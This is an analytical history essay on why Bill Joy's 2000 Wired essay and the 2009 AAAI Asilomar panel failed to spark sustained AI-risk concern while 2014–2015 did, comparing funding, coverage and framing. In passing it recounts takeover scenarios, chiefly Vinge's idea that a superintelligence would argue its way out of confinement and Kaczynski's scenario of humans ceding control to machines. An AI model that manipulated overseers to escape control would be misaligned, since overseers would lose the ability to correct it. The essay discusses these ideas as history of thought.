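# Why Bill Joy's 2000 Essay and the 2009 AAAI Panel Did Not Start a Wave of Concern about AI Risk, and 2014–2015 Did

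## The three moments, and what would count as a wave

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control or causes catastrophe, rather than harms such as lost jobs or invaded privacy. Scientists and novelists have raised this possibility for more than a century, but it attracted growing funding, several new organisations and the public support of leading AI researchers only in 2014 and 2015. Prominent people had presented the subject to a wide public in 2000 and 2009, but nothing on that scale followed.

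Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the technology magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could wipe out humanity. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous of these technologies and some of the research behind them.

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, when he convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, with Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chairs. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Among other subjects, it considered the fear of runaway AI and judged it unlikely to come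 true.

The third moment lasted several months. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk publicly warned about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and released an open letter on 11 January calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Musk announced a $10 million gift for such research on 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

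### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published an argument that the panel examined directly and that Joy encountered in a later, looser form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The idea reached the cinema early. According to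 History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while filming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL takes over a spaceship.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that a machine of that kind would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He used "singularity" for the point after which smarter-than-human minds drive change too fast for anyone to foresee, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also doubted that such a machine could be confined. If it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, he argued, it would, over years of its own time, find some helpful-sounding advice that set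 it free. Seven years before Joy proposed relinquishment, Vinge objected that laws against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was hopeful, and predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology. A partial preprint of the book, which Kurzweil gave Joy in a hotel bar in 1998, made Joy start to worry. Joy was more alarmed by self-replication, the power of a robot or an engineered microbe to copy itself, than by machines improving their own intelligence, which was Good's fear. By 2009 Kurzweil's ideas had a following in Silicon Valley, and Horvitz compared them to the Rapture in an interview for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). An AI researcher who took up the subject that year risked being associated with that following.

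### What counts as a wave

A wave here means a lasting rise in concern about AI risk within about two years of an event. Its signs are press coverage, public backing from AI researchers, funding and new organisations, all of which must last beyond those two years. Sociologists use the word similarly. In Muehlhauser's 2014 interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel, a sociologist, describes how scholars code decades of newspaper reports on strikes and marches and find that protests cluster in waves with calmer periods between them.

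The longest data series is on press coverage. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) extracted some 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from more than three million New York Times articles published since 1986. Three paid crowd workers rated each paragraph for its relevance, its mood and the particular hopes and fears in it. From late 2009, articles mentioning AI rose steeply as a share of all Times articles. Fear of losing control of AI also rose, to more than triple its 1980s share of AI articles, but there were only 231 mentions of it in thirty years. The counting rule was also generous, since a mention counted if just one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different theme, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

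So a rise in AI coverage does not by itself show a rise in coverage of AI risk, particularly when optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Horvitz also co-wrote the study after convening the panel whose influence it might show, which is awkward. But there are few alternatives. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) still opens its review of large-scale work on AI discourse with this study, and describes the literature as relatively small.

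Signatures are the evidence of researchers' backing. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. By the time AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter late that year, nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows. But the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions "potential pitfalls" and never extinction, so a researcher could sign it while thinking a runaway machine very improbable.

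Funding is easier to interpret, though it starts from almost nothing. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates spending on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Two organisations did nearly all the work in 2014, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. These figures cover only groups that they themselves or others in the field regarded as working on AI safety, and the industry share is a rough guess based on $300,000 per researcher. Even so, the growth is too large for those flaws to explain. It also lasted. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a major new funder in 2016, Open Philanthropy, and a new research centre,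 the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Many people read Joy's essay, although neither it nor the 2009 panel started a wave of concern. John Markoff (2000) covered the essay in the New York Times on the day the magazine went on sale, and John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered it in a yearbook of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The panel is a harder case because AI coverage began to rise within months of the New York Times' front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, and point to both that story and progress in neural networks. Horvitz (2014) wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI "has its roots" in the panel, and the 2015 open letter also cites the panel as a forerunner. One could argue from press coverage alone that a wave of interest in AI began in 2009,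 but money and organisations do not support that argument. Five years after Asilomar, the two institutes doing nearly all the work on AI risk were both older than the panel.

### Four explanations

The capability explanation is that warnings spread once AI visibly improved, above all through deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large data sets, which improved speech and image recognition from about 2010. If so, concern should follow technical advances and grow among people close to the work, and those who change their minds should be able to name the results that persuaded them. An eminent person's warning in a slow period should not spread. IBM's Deep Blue is a difficulty for this explanation, because its defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 was a highly visible advance and no wave followed. A defender can reply that Deep Blue could only play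 chess.

The messenger explanation is that whether concern spread depended on who raised it. Fame gets a warning into the newspapers, while expertise makes other researchers take it seriously. A speaker can have one without the other. Joy was well known, but he entered the subject, in his own words, "as a generalist". If the explanation is right, coverage should jump when a celebrity gives a warning, and researchers should be persuaded when respected colleagues give one, even without a new AI result or a new argument.

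The messengers also asked for different things. Joy wanted engineers to abandon promising work, while the 2015 letter called for more research, which many of its signatories were already paid to do. According to the framing explanation, differences like this one decided the outcome. If that is right, critics of a failed warning will attack its remedy or tone more than its facts, and people who dismissed a danger under one description will accept it under another.

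The institutional explanation is that attention fades unless somebody has the job of following it up. If that is right, money and staff should already be in place when a warning succeeds, and a warning without them should disappear within months, however good the argument. At the end of his essay, Joy was still looking for an organization to host the discussion. He had raised the issues at two Aspen Institute events and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up.

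Sociology offers some support for three of these. Frickel and Neil Gross proposed in 2005 that intellectual movements tend to succeed when high-status figures are dissatisfied with the direction of their field, when resources are available, when members have places to meet recruits, and when they frame their ideas to suit the audience. They offered these propositions as a starting point and did not base them on a comprehensive study. Improvement in the technology is not on the list, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. Muehlhauser had a practical reason to ask, because he was running MIRI at the time, six months before the open letter.

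### Three cases, four causes

| | 2000 | 2009 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI | Little sign of machines that think, by Joy's own account | Progress "somewhat disappointing", by the panel's | Rapid gains in speech and image recognition |
| Who spoke | A famous computer engineer from outside AI | Leading AI researchers, largely to reassure | Leading AI researchers, plus Hawking and Musk |
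| Message | Extinction; give the technologies up | Radical outcomes unlikely; work on nearer problems | Huge benefits; do research to avoid pitfalls |
| Backing | A magazine | A one-year study by a professional society | Dedicated institutes and $10 million |
| Wave | No | No, though AI coverage rose | Yes |

Every row of the table changes between 2009 and 2015. John Stuart Mill's method of difference requires two cases that match in every respect but one, so that the remaining difference must be the cause, and no two columns of the table come close to that. If we treat each of the four factors as simply present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and the three moments cover at most three of them.

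The sociologist Stanley Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists the assumptions needed to use Mill's method on so few cases: a single cause, no interaction between causes, no measurement errors, and causes that always produce their effects rather than just making them more likely. Interaction is the worst problem here, because better AI draws more capable people to the question, eminent signatories reassure donors, and donors pay for the conferences where researchers settle on wording they can all sign. The political scientist Arend Lijphart's *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (1971) recommends adding cases wherever possible, and the warnings about AI since 2022 provide some. Other kinds of evidence from within the original three cases can also help.

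One piece of evidence is what the participants said about their own reasons. Horvitz told The New York Times that he acted because of "the rising voice of the technorati", meaning talk from outside the field. The phrase about disappointing progress comes from the interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The 2015 letter, by contrast, gives progress in AI as the reason the research had become timely. This offers limited support for the capability explanation, because people choose the reasons they give in public. The accounts of 2009 also conflict, since the Times story opened by describing the same scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI.

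Musk announced his $10 million gift four days after the letter appeared, so the gift is a poor explanation of why the first 70 people signed, though it may well explain why interest in the subject outlasted the year. Jaan Tallinn's money could have influenced them, because it came before the letter. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the Puerto Rico conference that preceded it, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge.

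At least eight of the 2009 panel's 25 members also signed the 2015 letter, among them Horvitz, Selman and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. Their standing was much the same both times, so expertise alone cannot explain why a wave of concern started in 2014–2015 and not in 2009. Either they had seen something new in AI by 2015, or they would have signed the same letter in 2009 if someone had brought it to them.

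## Bill Joy's essay of April 2000: its argument and its remedy

Bill Joy had made his name building software and machines for the early internet. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he played a central role in creating Berkeley Unix, which the Computer History Museum describes as the first operating system with built-in TCP/IP, the internet's basic networking protocols. He left in 1982 to co-found Sun Microsystems, where he worked on its processors and on the Java programming language. He had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, according to Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership.

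The Berkeley philosopher John Searle was also in the hotel bar in 1998 when Kurzweil set off Joy's worries. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. In his review of Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books, Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, and argued that they would still not be conscious. His objection does little to reduce the danger, because a machine could displace people without being conscious.

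In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011), Joy gave a second account of the essay's origin. He worked out its story while helping with the Aspen Institute's Global Poverty Initiative, then took it to the editor of *Wired*, who helped him write it. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains why he was afraid and the other why he published. He also described a habit of mind that shows throughout the essay. He said that because an operating system should never crash, the people who write one are always planning for extreme events, which "gives you a particularly perverse view of the world".

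*Wired* was an odd place to publish the essay. Pethokoukis recalls in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that seven months earlier the magazine had promised its readers they would soon be millionaires. The essay is roughly 12,000 words with its notes, not the 20,000 that Markoff reported.

### From dependence on machines to self-replication

Joy builds the first part of the essay around a long quotation, whose writer supposes that computer scientists succeed in making machines that do everything better than people. In one scenario, people let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines decide better. The writer does not expect the machines to seize power or people to hand it over knowingly, but eventually society becomes too complex for anyone to run unaided, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the other, a small elite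 keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anybody else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a kind one would keep them like domestic animals.

Joy waits until this point to name the writer as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The passage comes from Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), which The New York Times and The Washington Post printed under duress. Joy had found the passage in Kurzweil's book, which names the writer only on the next page, and he had been surprising his friends the same way.

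Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane and granted only "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Feral House nevertheless used Joy's words as praise when it published Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, replacing "this single passage" with "Kaczynski's writing".

The passage Joy quotes from Kaczynski is the essay's clearest account of how people could lose control of AI, and it does not depend on a malicious machine or a malicious person. But Kaczynski opens with "let us postulate" and describes only what would follow if intelligent machines existed. He gives no reason to think that anyone could build them.

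Joy's second source was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years of the arrival of northern placental mammals. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people. Joy took these worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose scientific knowledge he respected more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was responding to Kurzweil's idea of merging with robots. His answer would not ease the worry Kaczynski raised, because in Kaczynski's scenario people lose control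 by getting used to the machines.

From here on Joy writes less about intelligence than about self-replication, the danger he thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (he calls them GNR) had in common. A bomb explodes once, he writes, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He knew about runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it takes down a machine or a service, and he thought it could do far more damage in the physical world.

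For genetics, Joy imagines an engineered plague, like the one a grieving molecular biologist releases in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. For nanotechnology, he borrows a scenario from Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularised the idea of "assemblers", tiny machines that build things atom by atom. Assemblers that could feed on almost anything and copy themselves might reduce the biosphere to dust in days, an outcome known as "gray goo". For robotics, he cites Moravec's marketplace and the Borg, the half-robotic villains of *Star Trek*.

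Joy then argued that an individual or a small group could use GNR to cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. Joy thought GNR would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, only knowledge, and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had kept much of the earlier work in their own laboratories.

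This is a stronger argument about biology than about AI. Joy describes terrorist uses for an engineered microbe and for a nanodevice, but none for an intelligent robot. The robots in Kaczynski's and Moravec's scenarios belong to whole industries and societies, and the harm comes from everybody using them. In 2011 Joy told the Computer History Museum that the essay had been about "a small number of individuals doing terrorism". The attacks of September 2001 had probably coloured his memory by then, but his summary, which omits AI risk, fits much of the essay.

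### Why Joy chose relinquishment

Joy uses the atomic bomb as his historical model. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the project because he feared Hitler might get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy suspects the real reason was momentum, because the first test was nearly ready. The physicists ran the test even though they had once worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, a risk that a revised calculation put at three in a million. After the war the United States proposed international control of nuclear work, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that a project can continue after its original purpose is gone, and that the chance to prevent an arms race passes quickly.

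Joy then cites two estimates of how likely extinction is. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither man was estimating the danger from AI alone, and Joy does not explain how either arrived at his estimate.

Joy considers two other remedies before proposing his own. The first is to leave Earth, using probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. He objects that most people would be left behind, and that those who left might take their problems with them. The second is to build shields against the dangerous technologies. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, which would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replies that such a system could itself attack the biosphere, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. He briefly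 extends his objection to shields against genetic engineering and robotics, saying that nobody could build them in time and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

Those two sentences are nearly all he says about protecting people from AI by technical means. He mentions Moravec's suggestion that laws should require robot companies to be "nice", and includes a footnote on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He never considers research into how to make an intelligent machine safe or controllable, even to reject it.

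The remaining option is relinquishment. Joy's precedent is the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. American leaders had concluded that the weapons would take great effort to create but could then easily be copied, so developing them would only add to the threats the country faced. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, and one banning chemical weapons followed in 1993.

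Joy acknowledges that relinquishing GNR would be much harder. He writes that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. Nuclear tests leave measurable radioactivity, and civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably easy to separate, but GNR has no such dividing line. Inspectors would need a system like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering companies' computers as well as their buildings. Firms would want new protection for their intellectual property before they opened their files, and Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm.

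Joy does not say which research should stop. He writes that people would first have to agree on what they wanted as a species, and "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish". For biology, the list might start with work on making diseases more contagious. A list for AI would be much harder to draw up, because on Joy's own account faster computers are what make an intelligent robot possible, and everyone who uses a computer wants a faster one. An inspector would have great trouble telling forbidden research from ordinary work at Sun Microsystems. Joy came close to this problem when he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, which he could imagine but did not yet believe. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil, who said he had helped alert Joy to the dangers, accepted only a "fine-grained"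 relinquishment of particular designs.

### The forecast of intelligent machines by 2030

Joy's case for AI risk is short once the microbes and nanodevices are set aside, and it does not rest on anything that AI systems could do in 2000. He writes that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Computers' capacity to "think" was "so clearly absent" that the possibility had always seemed very distant. Of his work on Berkeley Unix, he says, "And, frankly, I saw no robots here, or anywhere near." His memory of a job some 20 years earlier is weak evidence about robotics in 2000, but the essay offers nothing better, and the only existing robots it mentions are pets.

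News about chips changed his mind. Until 1999 Joy had expected Moore's law, the observation that chips improve exponentially, to run into physical limits in about 2010. That summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy now thought that chips could keep improving at this rate for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build machines in quantity that were "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". The news also revived his fear of nanotechnology, which physicists had earlier persuaded him might never work, so two of his three dangers now seemed urgent to him.

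Joy does not state a doubling time, but his forecast implies one of 18 months. At that rate, a quantity doubles 20 times in 30 years, which multiplies it by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 30 years | Growth in 30 years | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 | About 1.07 billion times | 20 |
| 18 months | 20 | About 1.05 million times | 30 |
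| 24 months | 15 | About 33,000 times | 40 |

Joy's contemporaries used all three rates. Searle described Moore's law as a doubling every two years, and Kurzweil described it as a quadrupling every two years. Moravec (2000) reported in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that the computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Joy's forecast was therefore moderate for its time.

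A million was the important number because of an estimate by Moravec. He started with the retina, which detects edges and motion in about a million parts of an image, ten times a second. A computer vision program would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the same. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a chapter from the book that Joy read, Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times larger than the retina, and so put its computing power at about 100 million MIPS. Personal computers in 1999 fell short of that by a factor of a million. Moravec called this a "risky extrapolation", since it assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina.

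If all of this is right, an ordinary computer could carry out as many operations per second as a brain by 2030, but the calculation doesn't show which operations to carry out. Joy nevertheless goes straight from "human-level computing power" to an intelligent robot, which he thinks advances in computing could make possible by 2030, and from there to a robot species, which he calls "only a small step". His argument needs the unstated premise that somebody will know how to write the program, or how to get a machine to learn it.

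Kurzweil and Moravec had both seen the gap and tried to fill it. According to Searle's review, Kurzweil admitted that brute force was not enough without "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence", which he expected people to find within a few decades. Moravec thought engineers could do without a great theory by repeating the course of evolution in small commercial steps. They would begin with robots that had the computing power of a lizard, then build ones comparable to a mouse, which could be trained, and later a monkey, which could rehearse its actions in simulation. He could also cite progress in the 1990s, when experimental robots mapped unfamiliar offices and vehicles drove across whole countries mostly unaided. These arguments may not persuade everyone, but they at least address intelligence, and Joy left them out when he used the two men's conclusions.

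Joy had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, and wrote that they were "not nearly there yet". He took this as a reason to expect that a future full of intelligent machines would go badly. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that such machines would arrive as soon as he expected. One can hold both views, because a badly designed system can still be powerful enough to do harm, but Joy does not discuss the tension.

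Six months before the essay appeared, he had also been vaguer about the date. In an October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy 2000), he already predicted computers a million times more powerful by 2029, but said only that people might create artificial intelligences exceeding their own "within the next century". The essay doesn't contradict this, and its hardware forecast had hardly changed. But Joy brought the possible date for intelligent machines forward to 2030 without citing any advance in AI to explain it. A sceptical AI researcher could therefore have accepted his hardware forecast and still seen no reason to worry.

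### What Joy asked of institutions

Joy mostly asked for a much larger discussion, among people from many backgrounds, "in settings not predisposed to fear or favor technology for its own sake". He had spoken at the Aspen Institute, and he had ended his 1999 talk by telling the American Academy that it could help bring such people together. In the essay he tied his request to the Academy's work with the Pugwash Conferences, held since 1957 to discuss arms control and draw up workable policies. He thought Pugwash had begun about 15 years too late. His other practical proposal was the scientists' oath, but he did not say who should write or enforce it.

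The essay proposes no AI research programme, organisation or budget, although Joy, as co-chair of a presidential committee on the future of research in information technology, was unusually well placed to suggest them. He also names no group watching AI, though the other two technologies he feared, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, already had people watching them. Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, and Joy complained that when he raised his fears, people told him that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things all day.

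## What followed Joy's essay, 2000 to 2008

Joy's essay drew far more attention than most warnings about technology. Markoff called him "an unlikely prophet" in the New York Times, since until then such warnings had typically come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream. A week earlier Joy had published a more cheerful cover story in *Fortune*, "Digital Wonders", which he told Markoff covered the computer industry's short-term concerns. The Washington Post also covered the essay, and CNN interviewed him. By July Karin was describing the "buzz" around it and urging scientists and engineers to join the debate, although he disagreed with most of Joy's analysis.

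Some of the attention went to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Joy had quoted in the essay, instead of to Joy. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the piece a "landmark essay" but complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on the Kaczynski passage. The confusion lasted, and in a *Wired* interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), Joy wished that people reading the essay on the web could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting the Unabomber.

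Interest in the essay continued after the spring of 2000. That October, Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, explained it to readers of a local newspaper in Princeton, New Jersey, under the headline "Star Trek or Terminator?" In April 2001, Joy discussed it at Stanford's business school with Katrina Heron, the editor of *Wired*. The Foresight Institute's notice for the event, *Bill Joy to Speak at Stanford in April* (2001), mentions "heated debate in science, technology, ethics and policy circles".

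Joy was less impressed, and said at the Stanford event that the high-tech world had barely responded, because the essay had come out at the peak of stock-market flotations. He was right about the timing, since the Nasdaq index of technology shares peaked in the month the essay went on sale. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Xerox's chief scientist and the head of a national supercomputing partnership had all responded with their opinions within four months, though Joy had presumably hoped for more than that.

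The crash ended the boom but may only have replaced one distraction with another. By the end of 2003, Sun's shares had fallen 95 percent from their 2000 high, and a company in that position has little time to think about 2030. The attacks of September 2001 are harder to count as a distraction. Joy told Reiss that his biggest worry in 2000 had been that people weren't paying attention, and "Obviously 9/11 changed that". The attacks made people think about small groups causing mass destruction, which was his argument about engineered disease, but they had no obvious bearing on machines escaping human control.

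The crash and the attacks also affected all three of Joy's subjects alike, yet press coverage of one of them, nanotechnology, grew quickly. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted 183 mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. Fast and Horvitz found that coverage of AI did not begin to rise steeply until late 2009. Distraction may explain why Silicon Valley lost interest in the essay, but it can't explain why nanotechnology became a public issue and AI didn't.

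### The objections

Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the broadest objection in an e-mail to Markoff. He wrote that people have made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there has been technology, because change frightens them. Most often, he wrote, they say that the next generation of technology is "really different and really scary".

This is a sensible place to start, because a long run of false alarms should make anyone slow to believe the next one. But false alarms are weaker evidence about extinction than about other disasters, because nobody would be left to record an alarm that had come true. A poor track record for predictions also sets only the starting odds, which should then be adjusted by looking at how the particular disaster would happen. Joy had a good explanation for engineered disease, since microbes already copy themselves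 and kill people. His case for intelligent robots relied on a forecast about computer chips, so Myhrvold's objection is strongest against the part of the essay about AI.

John Seely Brown, Xerox's chief scientist, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out. They replied in April 2000 and, at greater length, in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). They described the forecaster's error as counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", and their main example was nuclear power. In 1940 a Caltech physicist predicted household uranium plants and family nuclear rockets, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century. About 100 were running in 2001. Protesters, regulators, treaties, worried neighbours and high costs had greatly slowed the technology, and a forecast based on physics alone leaves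 all of these out. Brown and Duguid saw the same happening to genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable until consumers and farmers turned against them.

The best reply is that some of those brakes worked because of accidents. The worried neighbours on Brown and Duguid's list lived near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Most people survived both accidents and could act on what they had learned. Joy claimed that the first accident with a self-replicating technology might be too large to learn from. Brown and Duguid answered that anything self-replicating needs materials and energy from its surroundings, which limit how far it can spread. That argument is stronger against grey goo than against a plague, which gets its materials and energy from the people it infects.

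Brown and Duguid also compared Joy to Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, and argued that those men's warnings had roused people to prevent what they predicted. If so, that would be a reason to take Joy's alarm seriously and find somebody to act on it. They more or less accepted this, and thanked Joy for saying that there could be trouble ahead.

They were blunter about AI. In their first reply they called worries about robotics "premature" because robots could not learn in any significant way. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They also argued that artificial life would remain a metaphor for society, and no threat to it, at least until it could do things like enter a debate, take a class or survive a committee meeting. The Register's reporter doubted that a robotic world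 was possible in our lifetimes, citing "the relative failure of artificial intelligence", and wondered whether someone might one day prove that a machine can't be more intelligent than its inventor.

These replies are good evidence for the capability explanation. The critics dismissed the danger because of what AI could not do, and they named learning, the ability that deep learning later improved. They were right about the machines of 2000. But Joy's date was 2030, and "premature" is a weak answer to a 30-year forecast without some idea of how fast the field will move, which neither reply offers.

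Other critics objected to Joy's proposed remedy. Max More, a philosopher and a leading advocate of using technology to enhance human beings, responded in May with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on future technologies and slighting the people who had done it. Kurzweil argued that banning whole fields would drive the work underground, to people less likely to follow any rules, and would mean giving up cures along with weapons. The journalist Virginia Postrel was simply hostile in *Joy, to the World*, whose subtitle calls the essay "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto".

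One can answer that a bad remedy does not make a danger smaller, and that the American decision to give up biological weapons shows relinquishment can sometimes work. But Joy himself told Markoff in the week before publication that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. In 2003 he told Reiss that he didn't want governments to do it either. He wanted scientists to police themselves, and when Reiss asked what would make them accept that, he answered "Catastrophe". By 2001, Brown and Duguid already considered individual scientists' refusal to do dangerous work a weak solution to the threat Joy described. They also feared that so much gloom might leave society less able to respond.

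If the framing explanation is right, critics of a failed warning should attack its remedy or tone more than its facts. That is roughly how critics treated Joy's essay as a whole, but on AI they disputed the facts. His warning about AI therefore had few allies. People who thought superhuman machines likely in their lifetimes, such as Kurzweil, mostly looked forward to them and disliked relinquishment, while many who might have welcomed some caution about technology did not believe such machines were coming.

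The logician Selmer Bringsjord later replied to Joy directly from within AI research, first in a paper for AAAI and then in *Ethical robots* (Bringsjord 2008). He wrote that everyone seemed to have read Joy and that many had apparently come to share his pessimism, but that Joy's argument fails where it concerns AI and robotics. He conceded that the future may still be dark, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. He thought people should fear what some of them may do with robots, not the robots themselves. The scenario Joy took from Kaczynski is hard to reconcile with this view, because in it people lose control without anybody misusing anything.

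Bringsjord, who thought Joy's case had failed, was also working on how human overseers could ensure that robots obey an ethical code written in formal logic. He was treating the control of intelligent machines as an engineering problem, which Joy had not done.

### Why nanotechnology did better than AI

Joy's essay warned about both nanotechnology and AI and proposed the same remedy for both, which makes them useful to compare. Neither technology existed in the form Joy feared. Brown and Duguid described nanotechnology as "still almost wholly on the drawing board", and nobody had built a self-copying assembler or an intelligent robot. By the end of 2003, however, the United States had held a congressional hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, paid for research on them, and passed a law that required more of this research and contained a few words about AI.

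In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Issues in Science and Technology), Neal Lane and Thomas Kalil, who worked on the plan in the White House, recall that President Clinton announced the initiative on 21 January 2000, seven weeks before Joy's essay went on sale. He proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million in a year. Congress approved about $465 million that autumn, and by 2004 the figure had reached $961 million.

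Early on, the initiative's managers also promised to study its effects on society. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American academic research, held a workshop on the subject in September 2000, and the proceedings include a version of Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy. But in the 2001 fiscal year the NSF received few proposals for such research and funded none. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that the NSF spent about $10 million on it over the first four years, on subjects ranging from the ethics of nanotechnology to the history of a microscope. That was less than 0.4 percent of federal spending on nanotechnology, while the Human Genome Project had to spend 5 percent of its budget on comparable work.

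Yet $2.5 million a year is more than AI Impacts estimates the world spent on reducing the risk from superintelligent machines in 2014. The two figures cover different kinds of work, since very little of the NSF's money went to studying risks as drastic as extinction. Still, they give an idea of how much easier it was in 2002 to get a grant to study the risks of nanotechnology than the risks of AI.

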